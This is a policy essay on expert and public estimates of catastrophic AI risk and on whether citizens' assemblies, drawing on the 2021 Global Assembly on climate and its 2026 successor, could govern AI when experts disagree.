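Another group of experts gave answers that look very different. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed more than 270 experts, including staff of AI safety institutes, corporate risk managers and government policymakers. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years if companies carry on as they are. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with practical safeguards in place, according to the study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*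 (2026).

Much of the difference comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a million deaths counted, but so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion. MIT also charts mean probabilities, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A newspaper could therefore accurately report experts' estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 as either 0.3 per cent or more than 20 per cent.

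The heads of AI companies have sometimes given much higher figures than the forecasting panels. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 per cent. But Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. One chief executive's remark is also poor evidence of what staff at AI laboratories think. Pew's company group is not much better evidence, since it covers experts at any private business.

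### What changed after 2022 and 2023

Many of the numbers in this debate still come from two older surveys. For one of them, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and about half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

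In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 2.1 and 12 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

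Superforecasters in the 2026 panel rated the 50-death event as more likely than the experts did, so they are not always the less worried group. The panel's experts also gave a lower probability of catastrophe by 2100 than the tournament's AI experts did, even if progress is rapid. Recruitment may explain some of that difference. About 42 per cent of the tournament's specialists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

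More debate does not seem to bring the two sides closer. In a later project, the institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all subject specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's case well. Most of their disagreement did not depend on any of the developments up to 2030 that they examined, so waiting a few years may not resolve it either.

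### The public on the pace of AI

Polls about the speed of AI development are much more consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

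Other pollsters found majorities of varying size earlier in 2026 saying that AI is advancing too quickly. The share was 59 per cent in a January Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 71 per cent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports 63 per cent in February, with another 16 per cent not sure. The answer choices probably account for some of the spread, since people often choose "not sure" when it is offered.

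A government can learn something from a majority this steady, but not which policy to adopt. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast because of electricity bills may want cheaper power rather than a pause. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little about who should regulate. People who worry about AI may also consider other risks more important. In a Rethink Priorities poll on the biggest risks, 58 per cent named climate change and 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI came well behind both. Advocates of assemblies see a role for them here, since a few days of discussion can help people move from saying AI is "too fast" to working out what they would give up to slow it down.

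### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can change experts' answers. AI Impacts gave random groups of researchers different versions of its extinction question. The median probability was 5 per cent for AI causing the disaster in any way, but 10 per cent for the disaster resulting from humans failing to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Presumably naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

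The public's estimates of very small probabilities are even less consistent. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public how likely human extinction was, the median answer was 5 per cent with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, because daily life almost never requires it. If an assembly voted on a numerical estimate of extinction risk, the result would reflect the wording of the question as much as its members' beliefs.

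Professional forecasters also make mistakes. In an early survey of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But a member who expects 30 per cent of the panel to choose the slow scenario may not think it has a 30 per cent chance of happening. The discussion under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* records that critics noticed the error and the institute corrected its report.

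### Whether experts can supply the facts and citizens the values

One Project's plan, Rose's proposal and the four-task division all assume that experts can say what would happen and citizens can say what they care about. This works if the experts roughly agree. A hypothetical example shows what happens if they don't.

Members of an assembly can agree on values and still not know whether to delay the next generation of models, because experts disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the members agree that a delay would do 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 100. Delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 1 percentage point. One expert thinks it would reduce the risk by 0.4 points, preventing 0.4 units of expected harm, and so advises against it. Another thinks it would reduce the risk by 10 points, preventing 10 units, and advises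 in favour.

Values can settle the matter in extreme cases. If the members thought a catastrophe 300 times as bad as the delay, both experts' figures would favour delay, and if they thought it only five times as bad, neither expert's would. For any ratio between 10 and 250, whether to delay depends on which expert is right.

The members could weigh the two experts against each other. With the original costs, they should delay if they think the second expert has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of being right. But estimating that chance means judging whom to believe, which lay people cannot do according to the complexity objection. The experts cannot do it for them because they are the ones who disagree.

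How much harm a delay would do is partly a factual question too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. Someone who expects that gain will see more harm in a delay than someone who doesn't. Experts' forecasts also depend on values, since deciding that a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe is a moral choice made before any forecasting begins.

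The panel's forecasts cannot simply fill in the missing number, because they compare two kinds of world and not the results of a policy. The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow progress, but it doesn't follow that slowing AI down would remove 8 points. Progress might be slow because the engineering turns out to be hard, whereas a legal delay might push the work into another country or put off the danger without shrinking it. The assembly needs one forecast of what happens if it recommends delay and another for if it doesn't. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions like these among the remaining challenges.

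### What an assembly could do with divided experts

If an assembly hears both camps and lets each question the other in front of the members, the members may end up following the better speaker. Forecasters who spent 25 hours or more on each other's arguments still ended up more than a hundredfold apart, and members would have only a few days. Equal time also suggests equal credibility. In the example, members who gave the two camps equal credence would be far above the one in sixteen needed for delay, so the format of the hearing would have determined the decision. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly also had to choose whose expertise members would hear. A hearing is more useful for finding measures that both sides can accept. A safeguard that meant giving up 0.2 units would be worth having whether it removed 0.4 points of risk or 10.

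The assembly could instead use the median estimate from a panel of forecasters, so that members need not settle a dispute they cannot follow. But somebody must pick the panel, and in 2022 picking AI experts over superforecasters would have raised the estimate of extinction risk eightfold. Past accuracy does not help much with the choice, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally good on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It is also unknown whether skill at such questions carries over to forecasting extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes that questions resolving by 2030 will give some indication.

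Even the choice between the median and the mean can decide whether to delay. Suppose nine-tenths of a panel think that delay removes 0.4 points of risk and one-tenth think it removes 10. The median is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1, but the mean is 1.36, which is above it.

A third possibility is for the assembly to set a tolerable level of risk and leave others to estimate the actual risk. Regulators of dangerous industries already use such limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, has long treated a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death as about the most risk a hazardous plant should impose on a member of the public. Lay people can discuss such a limit without understanding how a reactor or a language model works. For AI, though, the same experts would disagree about whether a given model met it.

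The assembly could make more progress by also deciding who has to convince whom. It might require a developer to satisfy the more worried experts before releasing a model, or require a regulator to satisfy the less worried ones before blocking it. Citizens are as well placed as anyone to make that choice, because it depends on which mistake they would rather risk. The choice matters much more than it seems to, because experts who put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent might never approve another frontier model under the first rule, and experts who put it at 0.12 per cent might never let a regulator block one under the second.

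## The 2021 Global Assembly on climate and the question of global legitimacy

In 2021 a group of civil-society organisations ran the Global Assembly, the first citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world. They asked 100 people how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The assembly is the closest thing to a trial run of the worldwide AI assemblies that Landemore, One Project and others propose.

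### How the assembly worked

No list of the world's inhabitants exists, so the Global Assembly's organisers began by choosing places at random. In July 2021 an algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population, in a draw streamed on Facebook. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. A local organisation near each point, called a community host, was to recruit four to six candidates from within 200 kilometres. The hosts recruited 675 people, more than the plan implied. A second lottery then selected one person for each point, so that the group matched the world's population on sex, age, education and attitude to climate change.

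The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator, and each received $600. They presented their People's Declaration on 1 November 2021, the first day of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The declaration called on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, to add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to outlaw "ecocide", the mass destruction of nature. The members revised the text after watching the conference and ratified it in December.

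The organisers' documents differ slightly on how many people took part. Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* gives 98 and explains that 100 people started, one left after the opening session and another left at the end of October. The organisers' later summary, Global Assembly (2022), gives 99, of whom 98 stayed to the end, presumably leaving out the person who left after the opening session. Losing so few people in 11 weeks was an achievement, given how hard it was for some of them to attend.

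### What the evaluators found

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) draws on 48 in-depth interviews, surveys of the members before, during and after the process, direct observation and a sample of transcripts. A later chapter by six of the evaluators (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, *The Global Climate Assembly*) gives the number of interviews as 63. The team had ties to the project, since Nicole Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees and her research centre was a founding partner, but their report is critical of it. They chose to interview mainly members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so the report has less evidence about other members' experiences.

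At the local stage, the lottery was often not very random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a recruit, but some members knew their hosts from language courses or called them friends. Hosts had good reasons for recruiting people they knew. Lockdowns prevented door-knocking in many places, and one Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Still, people who know somebody at a campaigning organisation are probably more sympathetic than average to its causes.

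At recruitment, 32 per cent of members said that climate change was not a global crisis and another 8 per cent did not know, almost exactly matching a UN survey of world opinion. Yet climate denial did not feature in the discussions. One explanation is that the recruitment question did not reliably measure scepticism. Many members felt they knew too little to answer it meaningfully, and De Pryck and colleagues point out that "global" and "crisis" translate differently across languages, so a "no" need not have meant scepticism. The assembly's own question also took the crisis for granted, which left real doubters with little to contribute.

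Members also said little about adapting to climate change, a pressing concern in poorer countries, and hardly anyone attacked capitalism or economic growth. These ideas were also marginal in the expert committee that advised on the evidence, which had decided to concentrate on what could be done within five years. The members matched the world's population fairly well demographically, but their arguments covered a narrower range than the public debate.

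Members often treated the sessions as classes, with facilitators as teachers and experts as the main source of knowledge. One member from central Africa trusted only what the experts and facilitators said, not what fellow members said. The format encouraged this, because most experts sent recorded videos and members could question only two of them live, in a single plenary session. When someone asked why a witness had spoken only about women artisans, no expert was there to answer.

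Politeness also hindered discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to raise a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet so as not to offend a Chinese member of the group. The groups that Curato and colleagues observed supported a law against ecocide without looking closely at whether it would work. But members seem to have come to understand one another better. Mellier and Wilson (2023), who both helped to organise the assembly, report in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that the share who said they understood other people's perspectives "very much" rose from 28 to 60 per cent.

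Language and infrastructure made participation unequal. English was the common language, and 64 per cent of members needed an interpreter. An observer saw interpreters reduce long personal stories to one sentence, and a South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed an interpreter giving opinions that the speaker had not expressed. Some members had to borrow generators. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to join the sessions and then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

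The declaration had little effect on COP26. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Scottish First Minister Nicola Sturgeon endorsed the assembly, but no national government did. De Pryck and colleagues found no new agenda item or conference decision that came from the declaration. They also found only 56 online news articles in English about the assembly, so most of the people it was meant to speak for almost certainly never heard of it. Mellier and Wilson themselves think it fair to assume that the assembly had limited influence on institutions.

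The political theorist John Dryzek, who proposed a global citizens' assembly with colleagues in 2011, defends the Global Assembly in his foreword to the evaluation. He argues that critics should compare it with the other ways citizens can take part in global governance rather than with an ideal. In his view, the UN's consultations on its Sustainable Development Goals were haphazard and had little effect, while the activists who attend global summits are unrepresentative and come largely from organisations based in rich countries. He also notes that the founders of the United Nations learned from the failures of the League of Nations. These are good arguments for holding a second assembly but weaker ones for giving it power, because a body can be the best available way to consult people and still have no right to decide for them.

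### What a sample of 100 can represent

A randomly drawn assembly of 100 is as good a sample of the world's eight billion people as it is of Ireland's five million, because the size of the population hardly affects the margin of error. If the seats are independent random draws and opinion is evenly split, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for *n* members is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 9.8 percentage points when *n* is 100. The population, *N*, matters only through a correction factor, √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), which is 0.95 for a village of 1,000 people and practically 1 for both Ireland and the whole world.

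Ten points is still a wide margin. A vote of 85 to 15 would be good evidence of which side most people would take after the same discussions, but a vote of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence. Members who talk to one another are also not fully independent, so statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25 (an invented figure), 100 members are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 14 points.

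Small groups fare worse. A group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity has a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting no seat. A country of 10 million people, about one in 800 of the world's population, has only a 12 per cent chance of getting one. In 2021 Japan and Mexico each had about 1.6 per cent of the world's people and got no seat, while Singapore, with 0.07 per cent, got one. Such results are normal in a random draw. If the draws are independent, a country the size of Japan gets no seat about one time in five.

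Larger assemblies do much better:

| Members | Margin of error | Chance of missing a group that is 1% of humanity | Chance that a country of 10 million gets a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 37% | 12% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 0.7% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.004% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | practically zero | over 99.99% |

The price is that 1,000 people in groups of five need 200 facilitators, and most of them will never speak to each other.

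Quotas can guarantee places for small groups without enlarging the assembly. If the organisers reserve one seat in 100 for a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, that group is certain to be represented. But a seat for every UN member state would take 193 seats, and the 10,000 or so people of Tuvalu would have as much representation as India's 1.4 billion unless some members' votes counted for more than others'. One member also cannot show how opinion divides within a group of 80 million. A quota can also fail to work as intended, as the one based on the question about a climate crisis seems to have done.

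Neither remedy helps if hosts recruit people they know. If campaigning organisations recruited ten thousand of their friends, the sample would give a precise estimate of those friends' views but not of the wider population's.

### Authority and blind deference

Even a perfectly representative sample of humanity would have no obvious right to decide anything. A national assembly usually gets its mandate from a president or a parliament. Mellier and Wilson argue that a global assembly cannot get one this way because nobody is in charge of global governance, so they and their colleagues went ahead without one. But if anyone may convene a global assembly, an AI company could pay for its own lottery, choose the briefing papers and publish a rival declaration in humanity's name. Both assemblies might be equally random samples, so something besides the lottery would have to show which one deserved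 a hearing.

It is also hard to say to whom the 2021 assembly answered. The organisers defined members as representing only themselves. Six of the ten people in the leading circle, which set the strategy and raised the money, were based in Europe. Curato and colleagues found that there was no independent board to hear complaints, although in isolated cases members had not been paid. Such a board would fix the complaints procedure fairly easily, but it would not make the members answerable to the public.

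The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). If an assembly's conclusions bind everyone, the people outside it must defer blindly to decisions whose reasons they have not examined and whose makers they cannot control. Defenders reply that the members are people like us, so we would have reached the same conclusions in their place. Lafont answers that the members stop being like us as they learn and deliberate. If their views don't change, the assembly has added little to an opinion poll, but if they do, the members no longer mirror the public, which was the defenders' reason for trusting them.

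A divided vote makes this worse. Suppose 70 members vote to allow a risky AI system and 30 vote against. An outsider who shares the values of the 30 has no reason to accept that the 70 judged on her behalf. Voters also defer to politicians, but they know roughly what each party stands for and can vote it out.

Lafont thinks citizens' assemblies can serve democracy well when they start a public debate or challenge what officials are doing, because other citizens can then weigh the arguments for themselves. Her objection therefore applies strongly to One Project's GAIA, whose rules would be binding, and hardly at all to the Citizens' Track on AI, which would only advise. But an advisory assembly still needs the public's attention. In 2021 the organisers also let anyone hold a "community assembly" with the same learning materials, and about 1,300 people from at least 41 countries did, or one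 in every six million people worldwide.

### Why not stay local?

The case for a global assembly rests on the all-affected principle. A national assembly leaves out people in other countries who will be affected by the result, and its members may not give them much thought. Global Assembly notes that members of Britain's national climate assembly ranked global fairness 19th out of 26 principles. An American assembly on AI might similarly give little weight to risks that fall on Kenyans.

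The principle is difficult to apply. Who is affected depends on what gets decided, which may depend on who takes part, so the principle cannot determine the participants in advance. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that it would have to include everyone who might be affected, which for many decisions means nearly everybody. Afsoun Afsahi has proposed giving the most say to those most deeply affected. On climate, this would favour the Pacific islands and Haiti, which had no seats in the 2021 assembly. On AI, the people most affected depend on the question. Extinction would affect everyone, so a lottery weighted by population seems about right, but if the question is automation, call-centre workers may have a claim to extra seats. No lottery can include people who have not been born yet, although an AI catastrophe would affect them most.

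Existing global bodies do not satisfy the principle either. At the UN, governments speak for their people whether or not they were elected. An elected world parliament would be more accountable in theory, but De Pryck and colleagues recount Dryzek's reasons for thinking it unworkable. The United States might reject a rival to Congress, China might see competitive elections as a threat, and each member would have an enormous and very mixed constituency. Frontier AI companies already make decisions that affect billions of people who have no say in them. An assembly compares well with these arrangements, but a government has usually consented to the treaties that bind it and can often withdraw, whereas nobody could opt out of a binding global assembly.

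Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded the Governance Lab at New York University, and Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext argue for engaging the public locally and regionally. People encounter AI in their own schools, hospitals and workplaces, and a city or region can act on what they conclude. Local assemblies also weaken Lafont's objection, although their sampling error is the same as that of a global assembly of equal size. In a city of 100,000, one person in 1,000 sits in an assembly of 100, so many residents will know a member or can go and hear one speak. Residents can also vote out a council that ignores the result.

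But a city cannot decide when a company in another country may release a frontier model, so local assemblies work well for governing how AI is used but poorly for its most dangerous risks. Linking these assemblies helps only a little. In 2009, 2012 and 2015, the World Wide Views project held one-day citizen consultations in many countries before major environmental conferences, but participants did not deliberate across borders. Researchers found that the 2009 round, on global warming, had limited influence on policy. If each country's citizens discuss a slowdown separately, they don't have to justify an exception for their own country to people from other countries.

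### The permanent assembly and its docking

The organisers of the 2021 assembly wanted a permanent body, and Levaï and Wilson presented the assembly's successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, as a way to move the climate conferences from negotiation to action. This time it had a government's support. In November 2025, Brazil, which held the COP30 presidency, launched a Citizens' Track for climate that would link local assemblies to the global one. According to PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), ordinary citizens would have a "direct, formal role" in climate policy.

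The new body's first assembly was on food and climate. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes 14 three-hour online sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, with 105 members. The members came from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. The organisers again drew points on a map by lot, but gave slightly more weight to regions threatened by climate change, much as Afsahi's principle would suggest.

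At least 85 per cent of members supported each of the assembly's 22 calls to action. Rich Wilson, an organiser of the 2021 assembly, writes in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that members wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points during the process. These proposals are more specific than most of the 2021 declaration, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities. The briefing materials could still have influenced members. Wilson says nobody engineered the shift, but as an organiser he is not an independent source.

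The assembly's link to the COP was stronger than in 2021 but still loose. Brazil, the assembly's main sponsor, handed the COP presidency to Turkey when COP31 opened in Antalya in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference then failed to agree on its central "pact". This was the most prominent text in which governments could have taken up the citizens' calls. *After Antalya* (Rekers and Rekers, 2026) explains that organisations outside government can attend only as observers, who cannot vote or negotiate text. Even with a stronger link, citizens could have got no more out of the conference than its governments were able to agree on.

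### From climate to AI

The Global Assembly showed that organisers can recruit people across the world and keep them for weeks. A global assembly on AI would face the same sampling errors, power cuts and hosts who recruit their friends. Machine interpretation, which Curato and colleagues recommended trying, might now remove much of the language problem. But if the model doing the interpreting comes from a company whose conduct is under discussion, members would need some way to check its translations.

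Deference to experts would do more harm in an assembly on AI than in one on climate. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so members who repeated the briefing were at least repeating something well established. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so an AI assembly would need opposing experts in the small groups to answer questions, and facilitators who invite disagreement. The silence about the Chinese coal plant is also a warning for any assembly that hopes to act as a witness between the US and Chinese governments.

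Connecting an assembly to decision-makers could be easier for AI than for climate in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas cutting emissions takes action by nearly every government and industry. One government or company could promise in advance to respond publicly to an assembly's recommendations, or to hold back a certain kind of model until an assembly had considered it. That would be a firmer connection than either climate assembly had. But the sponsor would probably want to choose the question, and people in other countries would have reason to question whether the assembly represented them.

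The successor to the 2021 Global Assembly took about six months, from drawing its locations in September 2025 to finishing in March 2026, even though its organisers could build on the experience of 2021. A question about a particular AI model could be out of date in that time, so a global assembly would do better to work on rules that apply to any model.
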